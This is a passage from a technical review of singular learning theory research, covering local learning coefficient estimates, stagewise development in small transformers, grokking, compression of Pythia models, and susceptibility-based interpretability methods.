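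Carroll and colleagues explain the pattern as a tradeoff between loss and λ. With few tasks, the specialised solution should have both lower loss and lower λ, so training goes straight to it. With more tasks, the transformer has more to store, and the λ of the specialised solution should rise above that of the general one. Training should then reach the general solution first and move to the specialised one later. With very many tasks, the specialised solution lowers the loss so little that this move would happen extremely late.

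The measurements partly confirm this. The estimated LLC of the specialised transformers rose with M and passed that of the general solution at about the values of M where the detour first appeared. This is the best evidence in the experiment, because the transformers took the detour even though a lower-loss solution existed, which they later reached. Changing the data also moved both the LLC and the course of training in the predicted direction.

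But the estimated LLC stopped rising once M exceeded 32, which Carroll and colleagues had not expected. They suspect that the transformers only approximated the specialised solution. The sampler also had not fully settled for the final weights of the runs with few tasks, which represent this solution. In flat directions, its noise could spread each weight by about 0.45, more than four times what the spring allowed in Pythia-1B, so the samples may have strayed here too.

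They also estimated the LLC during training. For some intermediate values of M, the LLC jumped around when the transformer left the general solution. For larger M the jump was weak or absent, possibly because the LLC was falling in all the models at that stage.

The runs with M of 362 or more are a larger problem, because those transformers never left the general solution. A Bayesian learner will always adopt the specialised solution eventually if the network can represent it well enough. The transformers may have lacked capacity, and smaller ones did have slightly lower thresholds. They may also have needed more training, or they may have lost the ability to change, since many internal weights in similar transformers collapse towards zero at around this stage. Carroll and colleagues could not tell whether one of these explanations was right or whether SGD really differs from Bayesian learning.

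Learning speed might also explain the detour. For a related classification task, Nguyen and Reddy built a model in which a transformer learns to use examples in its input faster than it memorises answers. Carroll and colleagues regard their explanation as more general, but they did not test whether λ predicts the detour better than learning speed does.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly generalises. The early and late solutions both have almost no training loss, so the one with the lower λ has the lower free energy.

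Cullen and colleagues, who are not part of Timaeus, studied grokking in networks with one hidden layer of squaring units. The task was addition modulo 53, in which sums wrap around to zero at 53. Each network was trained on 40 percent of the 2,809 possible pairs of numbers. Across 100 runs with 1,024 hidden units, training accuracy rose almost immediately, while accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. The estimated LLC climbed to a peak and then fell as the networks began to generalise. Although the estimates used only training data, they reflected a change that was not visible in the training loss or training accuracy.

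This suggests that SGD can drift towards a more degenerate solution when the loss gradient is small. However, training also included weight decay, a small penalty on large weights. Other researchers have linked grokking to the size of the weights, so the penalty could have caused both the generalisation and the fall in the LLC.

Cullen and colleagues also compared formulas for λ in the memorising and generalising solutions, but the formulas don't show that λ should fall from the first to the second. For the memorising solution, they treat the first layer as frozen and obtain a λ of at most 27,136 for this network. For the generalising solution, they use their general formula for squaring units, which gives 80,896 if all 1,024 hidden units compute different things. By the same formula, λ would be below 27,136 only if the network effectively used fewer than 344 units. They acknowledge that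 a trained network may use fewer units than it has. But they also found that the final LLC grows in proportion to the width, so wider networks apparently don't just learn the same small solution and leave the extra units unused.

They compared the LLC with the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Both peaked before the networks generalised and then fell. Later the LLC kept falling while the sum of the curvatures rose. They conclude that curvature alone doesn't capture the complexity of a singular model. But the two measures can diverge in this way without a singularity. If some directions flatten while others become steeper, a count of curved directions can fall while the sum of their curvatures rises.

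The order of events also fits poorly with the idea that SGD follows the posterior. With equal training losses and a lower λ, the generalising solution should have the larger share of the posterior from the start, apart from smaller terms, but SGD finds the memorising solution first. Cullen and colleagues accept this. They use the theory only to identify which solution the posterior favours, and leave the timing to be explained by the dynamics of training.

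### An agent looking for cheese

Reinforcement learning violates Watanabe's assumption that the examples come from one fixed source. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the free energy formula to this case. In place of the loss they put the regret, which is the difference between the best average reward any policy can earn and what the current one earns. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The free energy of a phase is then approximately

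n · regret + λ log n

where n counts episodes instead of labelled examples. Each episode comes from some earlier policy. To judge another policy by it, they multiply its contribution by the ratio between the probabilities that the two policies would have produced it.

The theorem assumes that no episode can earn more than the best average reward available from its starting position. This rules out episodes that beat that average by luck. The assumption holds when actions have predictable effects and the network can represent an optimal policy. Under this assumption, the theorem covers the best policies. It covers worse policies, on which training may stall, only if they meet a further condition that researchers have to check. The theorem also treats episodes as independent given the policies, but in training each new policy depends on earlier episodes.

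The researchers trained a network with 15 convolutional layers to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In some episodes the cheese was always in the top left corner, and in the others it could be anywhere. They varied the share of each type of episode and the discount factor, which reduces the reward for each step the mouse takes.

In a typical training run where the cheese could be anywhere in 60 percent of the episodes, the mouse first learned to move up or left with equal probability. This got it to the corner, but it wasted moves by bumping into walls. It then learned to take a direct route to the corner, passing through the cheese if that lay on the way. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese wherever it was.

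Across 25 networks, the average estimated LLC was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, so the policies became more complex as the regret fell. Here too, any process that improved the policy might have caused the rise. Elliott and colleagues also chose the settings for this comparison because those settings most often produced two transitions.

The phases depended on the training data. When the cheese is always in the corner, the mouse never learns to look for it anywhere else, as earlier researchers had found. When the cheese can be anywhere every time, the phases that favour the corner don't appear. When the training data mixes the two, those phases appear as intermediate stages. Stopping training during the second phase would produce a mouse that heads for the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere.

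Reaching the cheese in 10 steps instead of 20 increases the reward by about 0.15 with a discount factor of 0.98, but by only 0.09 with a factor of 0.99. As the theory predicts, the direct route took longer to appear with the higher factor, and in two of the twelve combinations of settings the mouse skipped the second phase. A purely dynamical explanation fits this result just as well, because a smaller gain in reward should also give SGD a weaker signal to learn from.

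The last phase of training is more informative because the estimated LLC gradually fell in every run, although the policy and the regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues take this as a sign that SGD was finding simpler ways to represent the same behaviour.

### Does SGD follow the posterior?

The posterior changes only when the data changes, but SGD can keep changing a network while reusing the same data. In the polygon and grokking experiments, SGD went through a fixed data set many times, so the transitions in those runs cannot be the posterior adjusting to new data. In the transformer and cheese experiments, SGD kept receiving new data. This allows a closer analogy, in which n is the number of sequences or episodes seen so far, but nobody has derived this analogy from the behaviour of SGD.

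One reply is that SGD with a constant step size behaves somewhat like a sampler, because its small random batches add noise. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, who showed that such SGD can approximate sampling from a posterior. However, Mandt and his co-authors assumed that the loss was nearly quadratic where SGD explored, and singular learning theory was developed for losses where that assumption fails.

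Another reply comes from dynamical systems theory. The critical points of a loss function strongly influence the paths that descend it, and degenerate critical points do so in characteristic ways. The posterior and SGD should therefore involve many of the same solutions, as they do in the polygon network. Carroll and colleagues suppose that SGD follows some principle of its own in which loss and LLC are central, but they say its form is unknown.

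The best evidence that SGD favours degenerate solutions comes from periods when performance barely changes. The LLC fell during grokking, and it fell late in training in both the cheese experiment and Carroll's transformers. The transformers had no weight decay, so a penalty on large weights cannot be the whole explanation. Lau and colleagues also found lower LLC estimates with higher learning rates and smaller batches, which supports the same conclusion. However, all of this evidence consists of sampled estimates, which ordinary curvature can also lower.

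In other experiments, training did not reach the solution that the posterior should favour, or reached it late. SGD stopped at 5⁺ instead of the 6-gon, transformers with many training tasks kept the general solution, and networks that later grokked spent a long time memorising first. The starting point or the route that training took might explain each of these results, and the comparison of loss and λ includes neither.

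The experiments show that small networks often learn in stages and that changing the training data can create, prolong or remove a stage. They also show that the estimated LLC usually rises when a network moves to a more accurate solution, with grokking as the main exception. The evidence that λ helps determine the order of the stages is weaker and comes mainly from the transformers, where the detour began at about the number of tasks at which the estimated LLCs crossed. None of the experiments shows that λ determines whether or when SGD leaves a solution. Researchers compared SGD with samples from the whole posterior only in the polygon network.

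## Observing transformers during and after training

Nobody can list in advance the solutions available to a language model, let alone work out their coefficients. Researchers at Timaeus and their collaborators therefore estimated the LLC at checkpoints saved during ordinary training and checked whether the estimates changed when the model's abilities did.

Much of this work concerns attention heads. An attention head gives a weight to each token (a word or word fragment) in the text so far. It then adds up information from those tokens in proportion to their weights and passes the result to the current position.

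An induction circuit is a pair of heads that continues repeated text, for example by predicting "Kowalski" after "Marta" if the full name has appeared before. A previous-token head in an early layer labels each token with the one before it, and an induction head in a later layer uses these labels to find what followed "Marta" last time.

### Stages in a small language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. It had about 3.4 million parameters and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. They trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. Earlier researchers had found induction circuits in models of this design.

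Hoogland and colleagues expected the LLC to level off briefly between stages of training, by analogy with Bayesian phase transitions. They fitted a smooth curve to the estimates, computed its slope against the logarithm of training time, and placed a boundary wherever the slope was zero or close to it. The boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the time scale and how close to zero the slope must be. Once these are chosen, a program can find the boundaries without further human judgement.

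Having found five stages, they searched for changes in the model that coincided with them.

| Stage | Training steps | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | It learned which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It began to use token positions and learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads formed, while the estimated LLC fell |
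| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and predictions improved later in a text |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No large change found |

The evidence for the early stages is fairly direct. The model's predictions were closest to the frequencies of token pairs (bigrams) at around step 900. Setting the part of the network that encodes positions to zero made almost no difference before that step, but did increasing damage afterwards. In LM4, the loss on the 500th token of a text fell relative to the loss on the 50th as the induction heads formed. This is a sign of in-context learning, the ability to learn from the text at hand.

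The match is looser than it looks in the table. The heads of the induction circuit began to connect in LM2, before any measurable change in behaviour, and the previous-token heads kept developing through LM3 and LM4. Hoogland and colleagues could not explain the fall in LM3, though they suspected that interaction between heads was involved. LM5 takes up two thirds of the run and has no known counterpart in the model's behaviour.

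A one-layer version of the model raises another difficulty. Its predictions also came closest to the bigram frequencies at step 900, but its LLC curve had an additional boundary before then and appeared to fall between steps 400 and 900. The researchers did not closely investigate why.

Hoogland and colleagues trained the two-layer model from five random starting points, and stages LM1 to LM4 appeared each time. In three runs, the LLC curve divided LM5 further, but the estimates were too noisy by then to say much about this division.

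### A regression model that gets simpler

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a much smaller transformer, with about 52,000 parameters, on regression problems like those Carroll and colleagues used. Here each sequence came with a newly drawn task, so the model had no fixed list of tasks to memorise.

The LLC curve again divided training into five stages. Up to step 1,000 (LR1), the model learned to predict roughly zero whatever the input, which is the best guess for a model that ignores the examples. From then until step 40,000 (LR2), it learned to use the examples. The estimated LLC then fell during LR3 and LR4, which together lasted until step 320,000. As with LM5, the researchers found no significant change in the last stage, LR5.

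During LR3 and LR4, the model kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on unusually large inputs, roughly those drawn with more than three times the normal variance. The ordinary test loss doesn't show this decline. The LLC curve doesn't show exactly when it happened either, since most of it occurred between steps 75,000 and 130,000, starting well inside LR3.

Hoogland and colleagues partially explain the falling LLC. Just before its output, the network multiplies each of 64 internal numbers by a separate scaling weight. Many of these weights shrank towards zero in LR3 and LR4, so the final layer computed its output from only a handful of the numbers. If a scaling weight and the constant added after it are both exactly zero, the final layer's weight for that number can take any value without affecting the output. Each parameter freed in this way lowers λ by one half.

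The collapse happened without weight decay or any other explicit penalty, which fits the idea that SGD itself favours simpler solutions. But the argument requires weights of exactly zero, and the real weights only came close to zero. Other changes may have contributed to the fall. The Bayesian theory also doesn't explain why the simpler solution came later, a problem that arose with grokking too. Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining these stages is an open problem.

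### Whether loss or curvature would do

Timaeus says the LLC can reveal stage boundaries that are not visible in the loss. This is fair for the language model, but in the regression transformer the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are also clearly visible in the loss.

Hoogland and colleagues tested curvature only in the regression transformer. They tracked the largest curvature in any direction and the sum of the curvatures in all directions. These measures revealed one of the four boundaries. They also moved differently from the LLC. For example, they started to fall around step 20,000, while the LLC was still rising.

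That turning point may be meaningful, though, because at around step 23,000 the model stopped getting better at refining its answer from the later examples in a sequence. The LLC curve has no boundary there. The match in timing could be a coincidence, but the researchers count similar matches in favour of the LLC at other points in training.

Hoogland and colleagues also did not test the closest alternative to the LLC, a count of the directions in which the loss curves noticeably. A few steep directions can dominate both the largest curvature and the sum of curvatures, but an LLC estimate can be closer to this count, as it was in Pythia-1B. Their results therefore don't show that detecting the stages requires anything beyond curvature.

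Other researchers have found transitions with simpler measures. Hoogland and colleagues cite work by Angelica Chen and others, in which the Fisher information spiked when a language model developed attention patterns that follow syntax. Olsson and others had described the formation of induction heads without using the LLC. The LLC lets researchers look for transitions without knowing in advance which ability to look for, though they still have to work out what a boundary means after finding it.

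### From coincidence to cause

Despite the word "drives" in their title, Hoogland and colleagues say that establishing a causal link was beyond the scope of their work. When a new circuit forms, the loss becomes sensitive to that circuit's weights, so the LLC should change regardless of what caused the circuit to form. The LLC curve would look the same whether the geometry drives development or only reflects it.

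To separate the two, researchers would have to change the degeneracy of the loss without changing the data or the model's current behaviour, and then see whether the model developed differently. None of the studies of unaltered training does this.

The curves also don't predict stages in advance. The smoothing uses later checkpoints as well as earlier ones, so the method identifies a boundary only after training has passed it. Hoogland and colleagues also drew the boundaries first and then looked for matching changes among the many quantities that can be measured during training, which makes matches easier to find. Their choices were natural, because earlier work had already singled out bigrams and induction heads, but a stricter test would fix the list of measurements beforehand and count the misses too.

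The main studies of LLC curves in language models come from Timaeus and its collaborators, so evidence from other groups matters more. In the bracket-matching study of Pythia-1B, LLC estimates did not pinpoint when an ability formed. However, that model was about 300 times larger than the one Hoogland and colleagues studied, and the sampler ran with different settings.

### Attention heads with different jobs

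The LLC is more informative when it leads to a prediction that researchers can test by other means. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) estimated a separate LLC for each of the 16 heads in the two-layer language model by varying only that head's weights.

Wang and colleagues first classified the heads by behaviour. Some attend mainly to the previous token, some to the current token, and two in the second layer are induction heads. They called the rest multigram heads, because removing them mostly harms the prediction of multigrams. These are common combinations of tokens, typically three or four, that may have other tokens in between.

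The LLC curves of all the heads looked similar early in training and then diverged. A clustering algorithm given only these curves sorted the heads into groups that matched their behavioural types. In the second layer, heads with a higher LLC tended to have memorised more multigrams, while heads with a lower LLC followed simple rules, such as repeating earlier text or matching brackets. This is expected if the LLC measures how much information it takes to specify a head, since a rule is shorter than a long list.

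The model has only 16 heads, and one of their categories is whatever the others leave over, so a good match is less impressive than it would be in a large model. Each curve also may not describe changes inside the head itself, as the Pythia-1B study showed. Wang and colleagues trust the order of the estimates more than their values.

They then used computer code instead of ordinary training text as the reference data. Many multigrams from ordinary prose are rare in code, so changing the weights of the multigram heads should matter less there. Code repeats variable names and syntax, so the induction heads should matter more. The estimates confirmed both expectations.

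Wang and colleagues also distinguished the two induction heads, which they label 1:6 and 1:7. At the end of training, the heads had nearly the same LLC on the ordinary text, but 1:6 had a clearly higher LLC on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that 1:6 had specialised in patterns that are common in code. They tested this by disabling each head in turn and looking at the tokens whose predictions worsened most. For 1:6, these more often involved punctuation, special characters and other structural patterns. This supports the prediction using a method separate from LLC estimation, although part of the evidence comes from reading examples. The test shows what the head does, but only suggests that code in the training data shaped it.

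### A circuit found through its LLC

Wang and colleagues used the same approach to find a circuit that nobody had described before. They suspected that the two layers first learn simple multigrams separately and later work together on more complex ones. To look for this change, they generated the reference data with a one-layer transformer. Such a model can capture only fairly simple patterns, so a head's LLC on this data should reflect how much the head contributes to predicting those patterns.

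Up to about LM3, the LLCs on this data were similar to those on the ordinary text. Then they began to fall below them, most of all for a group of heads that included the induction and previous-token heads. This was expected for those heads, which had taken on new functions. But the first layer's multigram heads were also in the group, even though disabling them still mainly harmed multigrams. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads were ceasing to process simple multigrams and starting to pass information to multigram heads in the second layer.

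They tested this on head 1:5, a second-layer head that helps to match brackets. They replaced the signals it receives from the first-layer multigram heads with average values and left the rest of the network unchanged. This increased the loss on nested brackets, starting around the time when the LLCs had suggested a change of roles. The replacement had little effect on unnested brackets by the end of training. A separate measure of how strongly one head's input depends on another head's output also rose between the multigram heads of the two layers during LM4.

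Here researchers used the LLC to decide where to look, then confirmed what they found by intervening on the network. The intervention shows that the heads cooperate, but it doesn't test whether degeneracy is the cause. The case is relevant to the puzzle of LM3, because a transfer of work between heads is the sort of interaction that Hoogland and colleagues suspected was making the LLC fall.

### Compressing a message

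Researchers have no complete list of what each component does in larger models, so they can't check LLC estimates against one. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) checked them against compression instead. If a low LLC means that many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well, then storing the weights less precisely should do little harm.

The theoretical part of their work extends minimum description length, the principle that the best model of some data is the one that allows the shortest total message. The message consists of the model, followed by the data encoded with the model's help. The receiver already knows the architecture, so the sender only has to specify a region of good settings, and larger regions take fewer bits to specify.

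The sender also has to decide how precise to be. With n examples, the best tolerance for the excess loss is about 1/n. A tighter tolerance spends bits on differences that the data are too few to reveal, while a looser one makes the encoded data longer. By the volume law, pointing to settings within that tolerance costs

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a bounded term. These are the same terms that appear in the free energy. Urdshals and colleagues prove that a code with this cost exists if the examples are independent and some setting of the network reproduces their source exactly. A singular model with a low λ can therefore allow a much shorter message than its parameter count suggests.

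The step from this theorem to the compression of real networks is informal. Quantisation, the method they studied most closely, rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. The good settings must leave room for the rounding error, and comparing volumes suggests

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

where d is the number of weights and ε is the tolerated rise in loss. But a region can have a large volume and still be too narrow. Suppose a network has two weights and its excess loss is the square of the first, so that the second is free. The formula asks for ¼ log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. A grid with equal spacing in both directions needs about twice as many, because it can't save bits on the free weight alone.

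### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000. They left out later checkpoints because the original training runs seemed unstable there. For each checkpoint, they looked for the fewest rounding values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. This tolerance is generous, since a rise of 0.5 lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 40 percent. Other tolerances gave similar curves.

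They repeated the comparison with several other ways of disturbing or shrinking the models.

| Method | Relation to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range of values chosen to limit the damage | Models with a higher LLC need more values; close to a straight line over selected checkpoints |
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | Same direction, but a poorer fit to a line |
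| Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones | Compressibility mostly falls as the LLC rises, but levels off late in training for the largest model |
| Random noise in proportion to each weight | Models with a higher LLC mostly tolerate less |
| The same amount of random noise on every weight | Complicated, perhaps because the size of the weights changes during training |
| Removing attention heads at random and retraining | Results too irregular to compare |

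In the best case, the straight line accounts for at least 98 percent of the variation for each model. However, the fits leave out some checkpoints, so this figure applies to much of training, but not all of it.

The agreement also supports the formula less than it seems to, because the predicted sizes are far from the observed ones. The LLC estimates are in the hundreds, for models with millions to billions of parameters. With a billion weights and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives at most about a millionth of a bit per weight. An unknown constant could raise the total, but the predicted differences between checkpoints would still be far too small to change the number of rounding values. Urdshals and colleagues list these unrealistically low values among the serious problems with current practice. The straight line is therefore an empirical correlation between an LLC estimate and compressibility.

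The estimates also suggest that the sampler moved too far. Urdshals and colleagues set nβ, the factor that multiplies the rise in loss, to 30. An estimate of 100 then means that the sampled models' average loss was 3.3 higher than the trained model's. This makes the right token about 28 times less probable, so the sampled models were no longer good language models. If their loss depends little on which checkpoint the sampler starts from, the LLC estimate rises mostly because the trained model's loss falls, as it did in one survey of Pythia-1B. Timaeus reports that a few hundred samples often give consistent measurements even for large models, but a sampler that moves too far in the same way each time would also give consistent measurements.

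Training time is the most obvious alternative explanation. The LLC estimates rise steadily with the number of training steps in all but the smallest models. When Urdshals and colleagues plotted the required number of rounding values against training steps instead of the LLC, the curves looked much the same. Models may become more fragile the longer they train, in which case any quantity that grows during training would correlate with compressibility. The Pythia models can't easily be used to test this, since they all saw the same data in the same order. A better test would compare models trained for equally long on different data, to see whether the ones with a higher LLC were still harder to compress.

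## Measuring how a model responds to changes in its data

The surest way to find out how training data shapes a network is to change the data and retrain, but each change requires a full training run. Researchers at Timaeus instead estimate the effect of small changes from a single trained network, using samples that SGLD draws around its weights. They call the estimated response a susceptibility, a physics term for how strongly a material responds to an outside influence such as a magnetic field.

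### From a small shift to a covariance

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, start with an observable, which is any number that one can compute from the weights, such as the loss on a benchmark. They write it φ(w), the letter that stood for the prior in earlier formulas. They then replace a small fraction h of the data distribution q with data from another distribution q′:

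q_h = (1 − h) · q + h · q′

Let ΔL(w) be the loss on q′ minus the loss on q. On the mixture, a setting w has the loss L(w) + h · ΔL(w), so the shift multiplies its posterior weight by

exp(−nβh · ΔL(w)) ≈ 1 − nβh · ΔL(w)

Settings that do relatively well on q′ gain weight, and the others lose it. Once the weights again add up to one, the posterior average of φ has changed by about −nβh times the covariance of φ and ΔL. The susceptibility χ is the derivative of this average with respect to h, taken at h = 0 and divided by nβ:

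χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

The covariance is over the original posterior, so estimating it doesn't require training on q′ or sampling from the shifted posterior. One set of samples is enough to calculate the response to any number of shifts.

Suppose the sampler returns four equally weighted draws, and one percent of the data now comes from q′. With nβ = 30, the weights change as follows:

| Draw | ΔL | φ | Old weight | New weight |
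|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 25% | 26.5% |
| 2 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 25% | 25.7% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 25% | 24.2% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 25% | 23.5% |

ΔL averages zero and φ averages 1.2. The product of ΔL and φ averages 0.025, so χ = −0.025, and adding q′ lowers the average of φ, which is an improvement if φ is a loss. The formula predicts a change of 30 × 0.01 × (−0.025) = −0.0075, and the new weights give an average of 1.1925, as predicted.

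The formula holds only for small shifts. If q′ replaced all of the data, the formula would give an average of 0.45, which is lower than every draw. The reweighted draws would average about 1.005.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, give two reasons for measuring changes in the posterior average of φ rather than in its value at the trained weights. The average depends on how the loss behaves around those weights, which they associate with how the network computes its answers. It is also easy to differentiate with respect to the data.

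### The response matrix

The distribution q′ can consist of a single example, such as one token y after a context x. ΔL is then the loss on that token minus the average loss, and the result is a per-sample susceptibility:

χ_xy = −Cov(φ, ℓ_xy − L)

Averaging the per-sample values over the examples in q′ gives the susceptibility for q′, so these values determine the response to every mixture. Their average over the training distribution is zero, because replacing some of the data with more data from the same distribution leaves the distribution unchanged.

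To study the inside of a network, Baker and colleagues chose one observable for each attention head: the rise in loss when only that head's weights vary. Its average is closely related to the head's weight-refined LLC, so a susceptibility measures roughly how fast the head's LLC would change if the data shifted towards a given example. This observable requires a separate set of samples for each head, which Baker and colleagues name as the main obstacle to using the method on larger models.

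If changes to an induction head that harm the model overall also make a repeated name harder to predict, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative. The researchers then say that the head expresses this continuation. If the changes that harm the model overall make the name easier to predict, the susceptibility is positive, and they say that the head suppresses the continuation. Suppression in this sense may only mean that the head makes a different token more likely.

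The susceptibilities form a response matrix with one row for each example and one column for each head. Baker and colleagues look for patterns in this matrix, which they call structural inference. Another method, called patterning, inverts the matrix to choose training data that should bring about a desired change in the model.

### Finding a known circuit

Baker and colleagues first tried structural inference on a two-layer language model with 16 heads, the same model in which earlier studies had traced stages of learning. They took 20,000 tokens from each of a range of data sets. They then ran a principal component analysis for each layer to find the combinations of heads along which the examples differ most.

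A single combination, in which all the heads respond in the same direction, accounted for 95.3 percent of the variation in the first layer and 99.1 percent in the second. The heads' susceptibilities tend to be positive for word endings, repeated text and closing brackets, and negative for spaces and the beginnings of words. Baker and colleagues think this reflects the model having learned to divide the stream of tokens into words.

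The second combination separates the two induction heads in the second layer, along with the two previous-token heads and a current-token head in the first, from the remaining heads, six of which are in the second layer. The first group is the induction circuit, if we count the current-token head, which the textbook version doesn't include. On the data side, the same combination contrasts repeated text with word endings. So the induction circuit expresses repeated text, and the other heads tend to suppress it.

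Without any labels for the heads, the analysis divided the eight heads in each layer into the two expected groups, out of 127 possible divisions. It also separated the induction circuit from the other heads in three more models trained from different random starting points. But the second combination accounts for only 1.8 percent of the variation in the first layer and 0.4 percent in the second, and the researchers knew which circuit they hoped to see. The third combination is less clear. It involves closing brackets and includes three heads that earlier experiments had linked to bracket matching, but also others whose role is uncertain.

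Susceptibilities measure something different from the loss. Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's susceptibility and its loss, or between its susceptibility and the damage done by switching a head off. The same token could also have a positive susceptibility in one context and a negative one in another.

### How the pattern develops

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) tracked the same model's response matrix through training. Each token in context has 16 susceptibilities, one per head, so they used UMAP, a standard method for plotting high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions. They call the resulting long, thin shape a "rainbow serpent" because the colours, which mark types of token, form bands along its body.

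The bands formed during training. At step 900, when the model had learned little more than which tokens tend to follow which, the types of token were still mixed together. At step 9,000 the body was still mostly mixed, but by step 17,500 it had thickened, and repeated text had separated from word endings. The induction heads formed between those two steps. The average susceptibility for repeated text rose slowly from around step 2,000, then rapidly from just before step 10,000, which fits the earlier findings about this circuit.

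The drawings also showed an unexpected structure. Some of the spaces and line breaks had separated from the main body by step 9,000 and later rejoined it as a fin. Most of the tokens in the fin were spaces that followed other spaces, as in indented computer code, and the farther out a token lay, the more spaces came before it. Wang and colleagues infer that the model had learned to count spaces, perhaps through a mechanism spread over many heads.

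Nobody has found the mechanism. The model may be counting spaces, but the order along the fin could also reflect its growing confidence, because another space becomes easier to predict after a long run of them. The fin probably also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because the one used here often leaves spaces as separate tokens.

UMAP can distort distances, so the shape of the serpent means little in itself. Wang and colleagues rely on which points are close together, and they checked the main developments in the original numbers. For repeated text, the second principal component's share of the variation rose from 2.3 to 6.4 percent between steps 9,000 and 17,500. The overall arrangement was similar in four training runs, even though the heads that did a given job differed between runs. This suggests that the arrangement comes from the data and the architecture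 more than from the random starting weights.

### Clusters of tokens

*Structural Inference* sorted tokens into a few types by hand. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) instead sorted tokens by their susceptibilities. They used Pythia-14M and 780,000 tokens in context, drawn equally from 13 kinds of text such as code, legal documents and scientific papers.

They first subtracted each token's average response across heads, which would otherwise hide the differences between heads. They then linked each token to the ones with the most similar responses and searched for groups with low conductance. A group's conductance is roughly the share of its links that lead outside it, so it is near 0 for an isolated group and near 1 for a random one. The search found 510 clusters, ranging in size from a few dozen tokens to several thousand.

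Many clusters group tokens by role more than by spelling. Asterisks that mean multiplication fall into different clusters from asterisks that mark italics, and opening quotation marks are separate from closing ones. Conversely, "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject, and different letters used as variables after a multiplication sign share another. A language model labeled the clusters, and people reviewed the labels. The researchers examined 30 random clusters more closely, and in most of these a single theme described over 90 percent of the examples.

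Gordon and colleagues take the separation by role as a sign that the model uses different mechanisms for the different roles. But an asterisk between two numbers has a very different context from an asterisk around a word, so any context-sensitive measurement might separate them. Testing for different mechanisms would require intervening on the heads, as in the experiments that confirmed the bracket circuit in the smaller model.

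They also compared the clusters with the features found by sparse autoencoders, a widely used tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. About half of the clusters (259 of 510) had a matching feature, meaning one that was unusually active on the cluster's tokens and rarely active on those of other clusters. The features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, because none were available for the 14-million-parameter one. The match rate is hard to interpret. A real pattern can go unmatched because the clustering puts a token in at most one cluster, while several features are usually active at once. Some matches may also mean little, because some clusters consist of a single token in a standard setting, such as the exponent 2, which most methods would probably group together.

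The clusters partly persist in larger models. Gordon and colleagues measured the conductance of the same groups of tokens using the susceptibilities of models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and it was clearly below 1 in all of them. This shows that the tokens still tend to be near each other, but a group can have conductance below 1 and still have many links to tokens outside it. When they ran a new search on the larger models, they found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. The larger models may respond to more patterns at once, which would blur the groups, or the samples may be worse.

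### Why such clusters might form

Gordon and colleagues also offer a theory of how clusters arise from the data. It represents the data as a table with a row for every context and a column for every possible next token, where each entry is the probability of that token in that context. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix operation, breaks this table into simpler patterns called modes. For example, if only a capitalised word or a line break can follow a full stop, one mode describes the average mixture of the two, and another describes the contrast between contexts that favour the capitalised word and those that favour the line break.

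Each mode links a pattern in contexts with a pattern in next tokens. If α labels the pattern in contexts and β the pattern in tokens, the susceptibility of a token splits into

χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) · χ_αβ − constant

The number s_αβ(xy) measures how strongly the pair of patterns applies to this token in this context, and it depends only on the data. The response χ_αβ depends on the trained network but not on the particular token. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar values of s, so their susceptibilities are similar. If the network has not learned to respond to some pattern, the corresponding χ_αβ is close to zero, and tokens that differ only in that pattern have nearly the same susceptibilities.

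The formula separates what is in the data from what the network has learned. But nobody can calculate the modes for real text, because that would require the true probability of every token in every context. It is therefore a hypothesis that each cluster corresponds to a dominant mode. The 510 clusters are consistent with this hypothesis but don't test it directly.

### Which training examples are responsible

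The observable can also be the loss on a single test example. The covariance then estimates how much each training example contributes to the model's answer. Estimating these contributions is called training data attribution. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with the classical one in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*.

Classical influence functions go back to statistics in the 1970s. If the weight of training example i increases slightly, an observable φ changes at the rate

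−∇φ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ

Here ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the example's loss, and H is the Hessian of the total training loss. Together they determine how far the best weights move, and the gradient ∇φ turns that movement into a change in the observable. In a flat direction, H has an eigenvalue of zero and so has no inverse, and the formula fails for the same reason the Laplace approximation does. Engineers avoid this by damping, which adds a small constant γ to every eigenvalue of H.

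The Bayesian influence function needs no Hessian:

−Cov(ℓᵢ, φ)

Near a minimum where the loss is quadratic, the Bayesian influence function equals the damped classical one to leading order. The samples there have covariance (H + γ)⁻¹, where γ is now the strength of the sampler's spring, so the spring provides the damping.

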